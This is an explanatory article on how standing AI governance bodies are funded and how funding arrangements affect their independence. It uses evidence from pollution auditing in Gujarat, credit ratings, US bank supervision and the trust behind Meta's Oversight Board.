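# How standing AI governance bodies are funded, and what funding does to their independence

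## What are these bodies, and how can a funder influence them?

A standing AI governance body is a permanent institution, with its own staff and budget, that sets, interprets or checks rules for AI companies and their models. Unlike a one-off expert panel or public consultation, which ends once it has reported, a standing body needs money every year. Those best placed to provide it usually have a stake in what the body finds. AI companies have the cash, but they also have the most to lose from a harsh ruling. Governments can pay too, but the body's criticism may embarrass them over their industrial policies and defence programmes.

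Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, largely control the market for outside testing, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The developers decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public gets to read. American legislators have started to create alternatives. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028, and in September California passed a framework that lets a state agency designate private organisations as independent verifiers.

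### The kinds of body

Six kinds of standing body exist or have advocates:

- A company-created board reviews the decisions of the firm that set it up, as Meta's Oversight Board does with decisions about what may stay on the company's platforms.
- A government AI institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, tests models and develops testing methods, generally without power to order a company to change anything.
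- A regulator has legal powers over companies, such as the power to demand information or impose fines; the European Union's AI Office is one.
- An industry self-regulator, or self-regulatory organisation, is a private body that an industry pays to make and enforce rules for it; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
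- An intergovernmental panel serves many states at once, like the United Nations scientific panel on AI, whose first assessment of the evidence is the subject of Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).
- A permanent citizens' body would give ordinary residents, whom organisers usually pick by lot, a continuing say over AI; Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, wants any new structure to be representative and accountable, and concedes that few people have described what a democratic alternative would look like.

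### Where the money comes from

Money reaches such bodies from five sources.

| Source | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: money that trustees must manage for a stated purpose | The settlor, meaning the company or person that creates the trust | The settlor | If the trust is irrevocable, nobody can take back what is already in it, but the settlor can decline to add more |
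| Levy (a compulsory charge on an industry) or user fee (a charge for a particular service) | The companies under oversight | The regulator, a minister or the legislature, within limits in law | The legislature, by changing the law |
| Dues, including assessed contributions, which follow a fixed formula | Member states or member companies | The members together | A member that withholds payment or leaves |
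| Appropriation: money that a legislature votes to a public body | Taxpayers | The legislature, usually on the government's proposal | The legislature, usually once a year |
| Donation | A company, foundation or individual | The donor | The donor, once the current gift runs out |

The other two columns deserve at least as much attention as who pays, which arguments about funding tend to focus on. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a grouping of mostly rich countries, surveyed 57 regulators of services such as energy, water and transport in 2021. Half were funded entirely by fees, 28 per cent entirely by the national budget and 22 per cent by both, and the OECD's *Financial resources* treats none of these as right or wrong in itself. Among regulators with fee income, 43 per cent set the fee themselves and another 45 per cent proposed it to a parliament or ministry.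 A company that pays such a fee can lobby about the amount but has no right to set it.

Each funding source can also fall short without anyone intending to weaken the overseer. Budget-funded regulators told the OECD they feared that governments would move their money to other needs. Fee-funded regulators feared a downturn in the industry they oversee, a risk that matters for AI because the industry is so volatile.

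### Independent of whom?

A body is independent if it is free to reach and publish findings that its funder does not want. Unwelcome findings are the test because a body controlled by its funder could still publish welcome ones. If a board has approved everything its sponsor did, an outsider cannot tell whether it was free to object.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for the testing of AI models. Evaluators must be able to exercise judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developers under test or from whoever supplies the testing infrastructure. The paper adds two conditions: the evaluators can run and repeat their tests, and their institution lasts long enough to keep doing so. An evaluator can easily be free from influence without meeting these two conditions. For example, a laboratory may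 be free to publish whatever it likes but rely on computing credits that expire within months.

A funding arrangement that secures a body's independence from companies can weaken its independence from government, and the reverse can also happen. An agency funded by appropriations doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but politicians vote on its budget. A trust funded by a company may be outside ministers' control, but its trustees still have to consider whether the company will ever give more.

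Government influence over regulators is common and often lawful. The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022) reports that 59 per cent of regulators can receive government guidance on long-term strategy, which seems unobjectionable, and that 23 per cent can receive it on individual decisions, which is harder to defend. In the American debate over AI, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the broader argument that many special interests, not only the regulated industry, could sway a central regulator. Both warnings about government are fair, but they leave open who should pay for the private alternative, and a private overseer that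 relies on AI companies' money would depend on those companies instead of on government.

An intergovernmental panel faces a different version of this problem because the governments that read its assessments also oversee it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that fit political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence to be credible.

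### What a funder can do

The crudest way for a funder to influence an overseer is to leave its formal powers unchanged but give it too little money to use them. Nobody then has to interfere with a finding, because the body cannot afford the investigation that would have led to it.

Earmarking, which ties money to a particular purpose, shapes a body's agenda. Gifts in kind almost inherently do the same. Masakhane, an African research community, built a safety benchmark called Uhura and ran it partly on free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues point out that because the team worked through commercial interfaces, it could study only the behaviour that the providers exposed, not the models' internal workings. Temporary funding can also affect staffing. One regulator told the OECD that it received supplementary funding for permanent duties, a practice that can leave a body repeatedly hiring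 temporary staff when it needs lasting expertise.

Choosing who runs the body takes longer to have an effect but may influence it more deeply, since a chair who already agrees with the funder doesn't need instructions. The OECD found in 2025 that independent panels take part in nominating the leaders of only 46 per cent of regulators. Career prospects can also influence staff. In a 2016 survey, the OECD found that more than half of regulators placed no restrictions on where professional staff worked before or after their time there, so an official could be assessing a future employer. These figures come from utilities and transport, where governments make most of the appointments. A company that appoints the members of its own board can influence it in the same way, and fewer rules limit how it does so.

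Funding alone does not give a board cases to review or give evaluators the data and model access they need. A company-created board can have years of funding and still have little to do if the company sends it few cases. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have restricted what outside evaluators could see and demanded very fast results. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees. That is a real improvement in access, but the companies grant it, and Kalkar and colleagues already see disputes over publication as a threat to it.

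Among the government institutes, wealth does not guarantee this kind of access. Adan and colleagues traced the roles of all ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes in three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. There is no record of two members, Kenya and Canada, running a model in any of the three. Canada is rich, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, although the documents do not show whether Canada chose its role.

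### Renewal power works in silence

Renewal power is the funder's ability to decide whether to keep funding a body once the money already committed runs out. Ninety per cent of the public regulators in the OECD's 2021 survey had annual budgets, so they faced this decision every year. The OECD calls the budget decision a "pinch-point", when outsiders have the best chance of exerting undue influence.

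A funder can influence a body without saying anything. Suppose a board spends $20 million a year, all of it from one company, and the current grant ends in December. In September the staff finish a report that will embarrass the company. The director guesses that publishing before the company decides on renewal would raise the chance of losing the grant from 10 per cent to 30 per cent. The added risk amounts to an expected loss of $4 million for each year the new grant would cover, and colleagues' jobs depend on that money. The director may publish anyway, but may also ask for another round of checking, soften the summary, or hold the report until January, and could give a respectable professional reason for any of these. The company has made no threat, may not know the report exists, and might have renewed the grant regardless, so the pressure comes entirely from the director's knowledge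 of who will decide on the grant and when.

Evidence for this is hard to gather because unreported findings leave no record. Adan and colleagues rely on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's 2021 argument that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel an implicit pressure to avoid results that could jeopardize their future access. Their own evidence, from twelve African evaluation projects, is suggestive. Control over the design of a test never by itself raised the evaluators' independence above "partial", and the two projects that reached "high" also controlled their computing and funds. The sample is small, however, and Adan and colleagues admit that the link follows partly from how they defined independence.

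The study codes a philanthropic grant as belonging to the evaluator for the funded period, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will, but codes a technology provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's. Money already committed therefore gives an evaluator freedom from its funder for as long as it lasts. All twelve projects ran on resources with an end date. A body's runway is how long it can operate on money it already holds before it needs another awkward conversation about funding.

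Renewal decisions would make overseers milder as a group even if no director feared losing funding. Funders tend to renew the bodies they find tolerable, and the others close. After a few rounds, the remaining bodies will be milder on average than the original group, even if none of them has softened its criticism. Kalkar and colleagues see a version of this among evaluators for hire, who have reason to be lenient when a client can take its repeat business elsewhere.

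### Capture

All this may lead to capture, in which an overseer serves those it oversees instead of the public. According to the standard explanation, given in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an industry has more resources than the scattered public and cares more about the rules, so over time the rules come to favor it. This effect is stronger where technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which is true of AI.

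In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count industry influence as capture only when it brings about a policy outcome against the public interest. They interviewed 17 experts in January and February of that year, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees most often named agenda-setting as a channel of influence (15 interviews), followed by advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10). Most did not think that American AI policy was already captured. Interviewees worried mainly about weak or absent rules, and much less about the textbook case in which established firms use heavy regulation to keep out rivals.

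The study is dated in one respect. No interviewee thought that companies were then pursuing capture through the design of governing institutions, but in 2026 three of the largest developers are designing one, whose merits are not yet clear. The sample was also small, non-random and focused on the United States. Still, Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding streams, among other measures, and one interviewee wanted them specifically for private overseers such as auditors.

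A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (June 2026), sorted the tactics into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Birhane and colleagues are more alarmed than Wei and colleagues, and they regard governments as partners in capture as well as its targets. If they are right, a public budget protects a body from companies less than it seems to. Their counts need care because lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles that came from the researchers' own circle, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 that came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The researchers say they did not set out to measure how common capture is. Neither study tested whether an overseer's findings change when its funding does.

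### Four questions for any arrangement

A funder's influence has to be assessed separately for each funding arrangement, but the same four questions apply to a trust, a levy or a line in a national budget.

1. Who sets the amount? If the overseen company does, it can starve the body without closing it.
2. Who can stop the money? The answer may be someone other than the payer, as with a levy that companies pay and only a legislature can repeal.
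3. How soon can they stop it? A ten-year commitment and a one-year grant from the same donor create very different directors.
4. What would stopping it cost them? Legislators who abolish a levy must vote in public and defend the vote. A donor who lets a grant lapse need not even announce it.

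## Do overseers judge differently when those they judge choose and pay them?

The best evidence comes from fields outside AI where researchers can compare an overseer's verdict with a second measurement of the same thing. Economists have done this for pollution audits in India, bond ratings, and bank examinations in the United States. In all three fields, overseers tended to be more lenient when they depended on those they judged. But the dependence took several forms, and the studies only partly separate their effects.

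A company may pay its overseer, choose it, or be able to leave it for another. These can occur separately, though arguments about funding often treat them as one problem. A drug company pays a fee to have its medicine reviewed, but it can't pick the reviewer, and within one country it usually has nowhere else to apply. A bank that can choose its supervisor might have influence over it even if taxpayers paid the supervisor's whole budget, because a supervisor with no banks left would have no reason to exist.

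| Overseer | Who pays | Who chooses the overseer | Can the party under scrutiny go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditor in Gujarat, ordinary market | The plant | The plant | Yes, by hiring another audit firm |
| Pollution auditor in Gujarat, under the experiment | A central pool | Researchers, at random | No |
| Rating agency paid by investors | Investors | Investors, by deciding whose ratings to buy | No, because the borrower is not the customer |
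| Rating agency paid by issuers | The company or public body that issues the bond | The issuer | Yes, by taking its next bond to a rival |
| American state bank examiner | The bank, through fees | The bank, when it opts for a state charter | Yes, by changing its charter |
| Federal examiner of the same bank | Not the bank, which pays nothing for the examination | The law, once the bank has its charter | Yes, by changing its charter |

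In the ordinary audit market and in modern bond ratings, the party being judged chooses its overseer, pays it and can drop it. This makes it hard to tell which of the three impairs the overseer's judgment.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, introduced a rule that plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors needed technical degrees, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

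Audit prices suggested that the system was not working. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably selling reports without taking all the measurements in them. The board only skimmed the reports because it didn't trust them. Plants sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the board never followed up.

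With the board's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues changed this market for some of the plants in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private auditors. They put 233 of these, picked at random, under new rules and left 240 in the ordinary market. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
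- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, taking the same measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

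Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary market, where auditors had no reason to expect it. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the audit readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the legal limit.

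Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. Some dishonesty remained, as auditors still put 39 per cent of the plants' particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' re-checks.

Perhaps the most telling comparison is within firms that worked in both markets at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it. The improvement therefore can't be explained by honest firms volunteering for the experiment while dishonest ones stayed away. When Duflo and colleagues instead compared the gap between each firm's readings and the re-checks across the two markets, the estimate pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant,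 because far fewer readings had a matching re-check.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed behaviour where the board was ready to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The average effect also depends on a few extreme readings at ordinary-market plants, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

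### Payment was one of four changes

Every plant under the new rules received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show that changing who paid the auditors made them honest. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to test each change separately, and they doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone.

If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, a firm known for leniency would have kept winning work. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but left the fee at the market price, it would not have covered the cost of the measurements. If they had raised the fee without re-checking the auditors' work, an auditor could have kept the extra money or shared it with the plant.

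The study does offer some weaker evidence on individual parts. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else that affected only those plants at the start of 2010 could have contributed, though it is hard to think of an obvious candidate. Re-checks also seem to have mattered. In the ordinary market, an audit firm reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-checked one of its clients. Duflo and colleagues call this finding tentative. If it holds, the fear of being caught can make auditors more honest even when their clients choose and pay them.

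Extra income alone seems a poor explanation, because firms working in both markets reported differently at the two sets of plants even though each firm's overall finances were the same at both.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. Around 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a typical year, with or without the new rules, although the main findings held after statistical adjustments for this. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. Re-checking also requires a measurement that a second team can repeat, which is easier to get from a chimney than from an AI company's safety practices.

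Duflo and colleagues raise the possibility that their findings may not apply where a few large firms dominate auditing. Each of those firms has a valuable reputation to lose, so its auditors might stay honest even when clients choose and pay them. Given recent American history, Duflo and colleagues doubt that concern for reputation is enough. Credit rating offers a good test of this idea, because two of the best-known agencies once had different kinds of paying customers.

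### Bond ratings and the issuer-pays model

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Under the older investor-pays model, people who buy bonds pay the agency. Under the issuer-pays model, which the large agencies now use, the borrower pays to have its bond rated. The borrower wants a high rating because it generally means paying less interest, and it can take future business to a rival agency.

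Researchers can compare the two models because Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until 1974, as Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) explain in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*. In the full study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's rating of the same bond. This controls for the bond's quality, which should affect both agencies' ratings similarly.

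While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began to charge issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that were likely to earn S&P higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. This makes the finding much more persuasive, because if S&P had relaxed its standards for all bonds, ratings should have risen for the others too.

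The study still concerns one change at one agency, and some other event at S&P in the same year could have affected the same bonds. S&P's ratings also became more like Moody's, but that doesn't show which level was right, because an agency that investors pay might be too harsh.

Default rates can help settle that question, because firms that deserve higher ratings should default less often. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for firms with more reason to slant the information they gave the agency or to press it for a higher grade. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for those firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest. Clients may learn over time how to present themselves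 well, so their ratings could improve without an agency consciously favouring them. Either explanation is a concern for a standing body, because it will deal with the same few companies for years.

Duflo and colleagues also summarise two studies that bear on how payment affects ratings. In 2011, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency, and found a larger gap where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In the same year, Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of debts. The agency's surveillance team judged these more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the size of their disagreement predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so distance from the client appears to have helped even though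 the payer was the same.

Rating agencies can earn more by being lenient. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* examines a recalibration that gave clients of Moody's and Fitch, another large agency, better ratings and lower borrowing costs. Whatever the purpose of the recalibration, the two agencies then earned larger fees and gained market share. That benefit depends on customers being free to choose an agency as well as paying it.

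### Changing the payer can change the bias

*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the issuer-pays model. It compares the model with investor-paid and government-sponsored ratings and concludes that issuer-pays gives the market a stronger and less biased signal. Its main evidence is that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones, even among the mortgage products at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

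This defence is weaker than it sounds, because an agency could inflate every rating by one step and still rank the bonds correctly. Investors and regulators who rely on a particular grade, for instance to decide how much capital a bank must hold, also need the grade itself to be right. The institute has a stronger argument that nobody has shown the alternatives to be better at avoiding ratings that are too lenient in good times and too severe in bad ones.

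Investors have interests of their own, too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds offering higher yields. The likely reason is that regulation makes some investors hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so an investor who wants a risky bond's high return also wants it to have a good rating. The paper is a draft about one agency, but it undermines the assumption that the people relying on a judgement always want it to be strict.

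A rating agency's owners can also influence its ratings without paying fees for them, so removing issuers' fees would not remove this source of bias. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment.

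Reform has mostly dealt with the timing of payment. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that required rating agencies to charge upfront. An issuer that has already paid can't withhold the fee because it dislikes the rating, but it can still choose a friendlier agency for its next bond.

### Bank examiners who take turns

Bank supervision resembles the work of a standing body more than bond rating does, because examiners belong to permanent public agencies with legal powers. Many of these agencies charge the banks they supervise. *Who pays for banking supervision?*, an analysis of 90 supervisors, finds that central banks are more likely to fund supervision with public money, while separate financial authorities are more likely to impose a levy on banks.

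In the United States, some banks have two supervisors and pay only one of them for examinations. A commercial bank can choose a national charter, which puts it under the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), or a state charter. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State departments fund their examinations through fees that rise with a bank's assets. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge these banks for examining them.

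Comparing state and federal examiners would prove little if weak banks sought out lenient supervisors. A 1994 federal law removed much of this problem by allowing the two to take turns examining a bank, every 12 or 18 months depending on its size. Because the turns followed a schedule, federal examiners had no reason to arrive more often in a bank's bad years. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the scores that state and federal examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. The scores run from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in serious trouble, and cover matters such as capital, loan quality and management.

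Federal examiners were clearly tougher. They issued 62 per cent of all downgrades, and 69 per cent of those that took a bank to a score of 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly undoing their federal colleagues' work. The gap was widest in assessments of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits while a federal supervisor was in charge. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for stricter examiners, in which case the real gap is larger than the measured one.

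The evidence on later failures favours the federal examiners, although tougher scoring is not always better. Banks that had received much milder scores from state examiners than from federal ones were more likely to fall into severe distress. A one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap was associated with a rise of about 40 per cent in that likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that federal toughness reduced lending. They acknowledge that they cannot prove leniency caused the distress, because nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random.

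The sample also limits how far the study's findings apply to very large companies. Only healthy banks, those that scored 1 or 2 at their last examination, joined the rotation. At the start of the period, the average bank had assets of $160 million among members of the Federal Reserve System and $95 million among nonmembers. The leading AI developers are far larger than these banks, and there are far fewer of them.

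### Did fees make state examiners lenient?

*Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (Rehm), an early account of the research, reported that the researchers partly blamed regulatory capture for state examiners' leniency, reasoning that state departments might cater to banks whose fees they needed. The draft itself (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states.

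CSBS (2012), the professional association of state bank supervisors and so an interested party, sent the four researchers comments criticizing the draft. Two of the researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks at the time, and the draft compared state officials with the Federal Reserve System. This does not invalidate the calculations, but a study of regulators' incentives ought to take such a connection seriously.

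By 2013 the main result was the same, but the explanation for it had changed. Agarwal and colleagues tested three possible reasons for leniency: concern for the local economy, lack of resources, and corruption or capture.

Concern for the local economy was the best-supported explanation. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones widened by around 50 per cent. A one-standard-deviation fall in house-price growth widened it by around 20 per cent. State officials may have wanted to protect jobs and credit, and so went easiest on banks when strictness mattered most. They could have this motive even if banks didn't pay their examiners.

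State departments that spent a larger share of their budgets on training, or that had more experienced examiners, were closer to the stricter federal standard. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to the assets supervised made no consistent difference.

Regulatory capture did not explain examiners' leniency well. Measures of public corruption in a state did not predict how lenient its examiners were. The evidence also did not support the "revolving door" worry that officials go easy on future employers. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter, possibly because they had better examiners whom banks wanted to hire. Career incentives are therefore harder to interpret than critics of regulators sometimes suggest.

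It is unclear what role fees play. Agarwal and colleagues did not have figures for what each bank paid, so they used size as a substitute, since larger banks pay more. Relative to federal examiners, state examiners were about 30 per cent more lenient towards a bank one standard deviation larger. Fees could explain this, but larger banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to change supervisor, and the test cannot separate these explanations. The abstract of the published version, also called *Inconsistent Regulators*, is slightly more cautious than the 2013 text. It still reports that federal examiners were tougher, but says only that the inconsistency "may" harm regulation.

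Banks can also influence supervisors without paying them. The Cato Institute's *Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement Actions* estimates that lobbying cuts a bank's probability of a severe enforcement action by 44.7 per cent, and that the effect holds whichever agency is in charge. Banks that lobbied also took more risk, so they probably did not escape punishment by being safer.

### The power to leave

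American banks can change supervisor by changing their charter, and some have done so to escape scrutiny. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks, or thrifts. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, say it moved because its previous supervisors had begun to examine its property appraisals more closely and disapproved of one of its riskier types of mortgage.

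The OTS relied on fees from the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets, was an important source. The thrift's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. A Senate investigation blamed the failure largely on delayed corrective action, which it traced to inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. If JPMorgan Chase had not agreed to take over the thrift's assets, the loss would have exhausted the federal fund that protects depositors.

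Fees, the usual explanation, may well have made the OTS reluctant to act. But however the agency was funded, it would also have lost part of its jurisdiction if a large thrift left. Congress later abolished the OTS, and in 2011 its thrifts passed to the OCC and the FDIC, whose supervision was stricter. National banks also pay fees to the OCC, so dependence on fees cannot be the whole reason for the OTS's leniency. A single disaster cannot show how much each incentive contributed, especially one that investigators chose to study because it had gone so badly.

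The option to switch supervisors can affect how a bank is judged even if banks rarely use it. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks in their sample seldom changed charter or location, and that these changes were unrelated to whether a state or federal examiner was in charge at the time. But they also found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how its examiners compared with federal ones. A supervisor that knows a bank could leave may soften its judgement before the bank says anything, just as a director may soften a report before a grant comes up for renewal.

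There is a reasonable case for letting companies choose their supervisor. Supporters of the American system argue that competition between supervisors limits unnecessary rules and gives a bank some protection from a supervisor that is tyrannical or politically motivated. That protection could be valuable where a government is itself a threat to fair oversight. But a company can also switch supervisors to avoid one that is merely doing its job.

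Rotation, which removes the choice of examiner for each visit, did not fully solve the problem either. State and federal examiners used to oversee the same banks at the same time, but later began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues compared state-chartered banks before and after this change with similar national banks and thrifts, and found that supervision became more lenient once the stricter examiner came only half as often. This supports having a strict second examiner present every time, regardless of who pays the first.

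Of all these arrangements, only the Gujarat experiment stopped companies from paying, choosing or leaving their auditors, and it also re-checked the auditors' work. The money in the central pool came from the researchers, who had raised it for the study. Nobody tested whether auditors would have been as honest if the plants had been forced to pay into the pool.

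## What does an irrevocable trust protect, and what does it leave with the founder?

In Gujarat, researchers funded the central pool that paid the auditors. A company can create a similar pool by putting its own money into an irrevocable trust, as Facebook (now Meta) did in October 2019 to pay for its Oversight Board. The trust protects the money already in it well, but it protects the people who manage it much less, because Meta appoints them and can often dismiss them. Meta also remains almost entirely free to stop giving.

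### How the parts fit together

The arrangement has five parts:

- Meta is the settlor, or creator, of the trust.
- The corporate trustee is a bank or trust company with at least $100 million in capital. It holds the money, invests it, keeps the accounts and makes payments on instruction.
- The individual trustees are between three and six people who make most of the trust's decisions. Each is entitled to $200,000 a year and the chair to $220,000, adjusted for inflation since 2019.
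- Oversight Board LLC is a company that the trust owns. It signs contracts with the board's members, employs their staff and sells review services to Meta. The individual trustees automatically serve as its managers.
- The board itself reviews Meta's decisions about particular posts and advises on the company's content policies.

Meta funds the trust, the trust funds the LLC, and the LLC funds the board, so Meta doesn't pay any board member directly.

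### Why Facebook used Delaware law

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, the people for whom the trustees manage the money. If the trustees mismanage it, the beneficiaries can sue. Courts traditionally would not enforce a trust without beneficiaries unless it was charitable. Some trustees still carried out non-charitable purposes, such as looking after a grave or an animal, but nobody could make them.

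Facebook's plan fit neither tradition. Thomas, Duda and Maurer explain in *Independence With a Purpose* that Facebook could not treat all its users as beneficiaries, and that reviewing a company's decisions about posts is not a charitable purpose in the usual legal sense. Facebook could have run the board inside the company, but then the board probably would not have been independent enough.

Delaware offered another option, the non-charitable purpose trust. State law allows a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", and sets no limit on how long it can last. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that 35 states have adopted in some form, limits most such trusts to 21 years, while its official commentary rules out frivolous or capricious purposes. Thomas and colleagues point out that under the Code's approach a court might even object to a trust because it held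 too much money for its purpose, which would be a serious problem for anyone endowing a permanent overseer.

The drawback of this flexibility is that Facebook and Instagram users cannot sue as beneficiaries if the trustees fail them. The trust agreement mentions the possibility of an "enforcer" under Delaware's statute but does not appoint one, so policing the trustees is left to the trustees themselves or to Meta.

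### What Meta gave up

Clause 1.4 of the current trust agreement, as amended up to December 2025, prevents Meta and any other donor from revoking the trust (Oversight Board, 2025). Under clause 1.6, donors also give up all their interests in what they have contributed, subject to the rest of the agreement.

Section 7 allows the trust to last for as long as Delaware law permits. If it ended, Section 8 would send any leftover money to organisations that protect free expression rather than back to Meta. Meta and the individual trustees choose the recipients together, but only the trustees can decide that the trust's purpose has become impossible to fulfil.

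These clauses apply only to money that has reached the trust. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the original agreement, records an initial gift of $100. Far larger sums followed, but the agreement did not require Facebook to pay them.

Clause 1.2 still requires no one to contribute more, with one exception. If the trust cannot afford the insurance premiums for the LLC's managers, Meta must pay them under clause 6.8.2. This is therefore Meta's only firm financial commitment. In 2019 the duty applied only during the opening months, while the corporate trustee was also standing in as the individual trustee.

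Clause 6.13, which was not in the 2019 agreement, lets the trustees send Meta a financial report and recommend further funding. Meta has "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to follow the recommendation.

### What Meta can veto

The individual trustees can amend the agreement only with Meta's consent (clause 1.5). Clause 5.4 lists 14 other provisions under which the trustees need Meta's permission to act. Among other things, they need it to:

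- change the board's charter, which sets out its authority and jurisdiction
- adopt a new investment plan or sell trust property
- create another company, or merge or liquidate the existing one
- move money to another trust or move the trust out of Delaware
- remove the corporate trustee, which also takes the votes of more than 66 per cent of the individual trustees, or four out of six.

Clause 4.16.1 exempts trustees from the usual legal rules on conflicts of interest if Meta consents. Meta is a poor choice to give that consent, because the conflict that should worry outsiders most is a trustee's connection to Meta.

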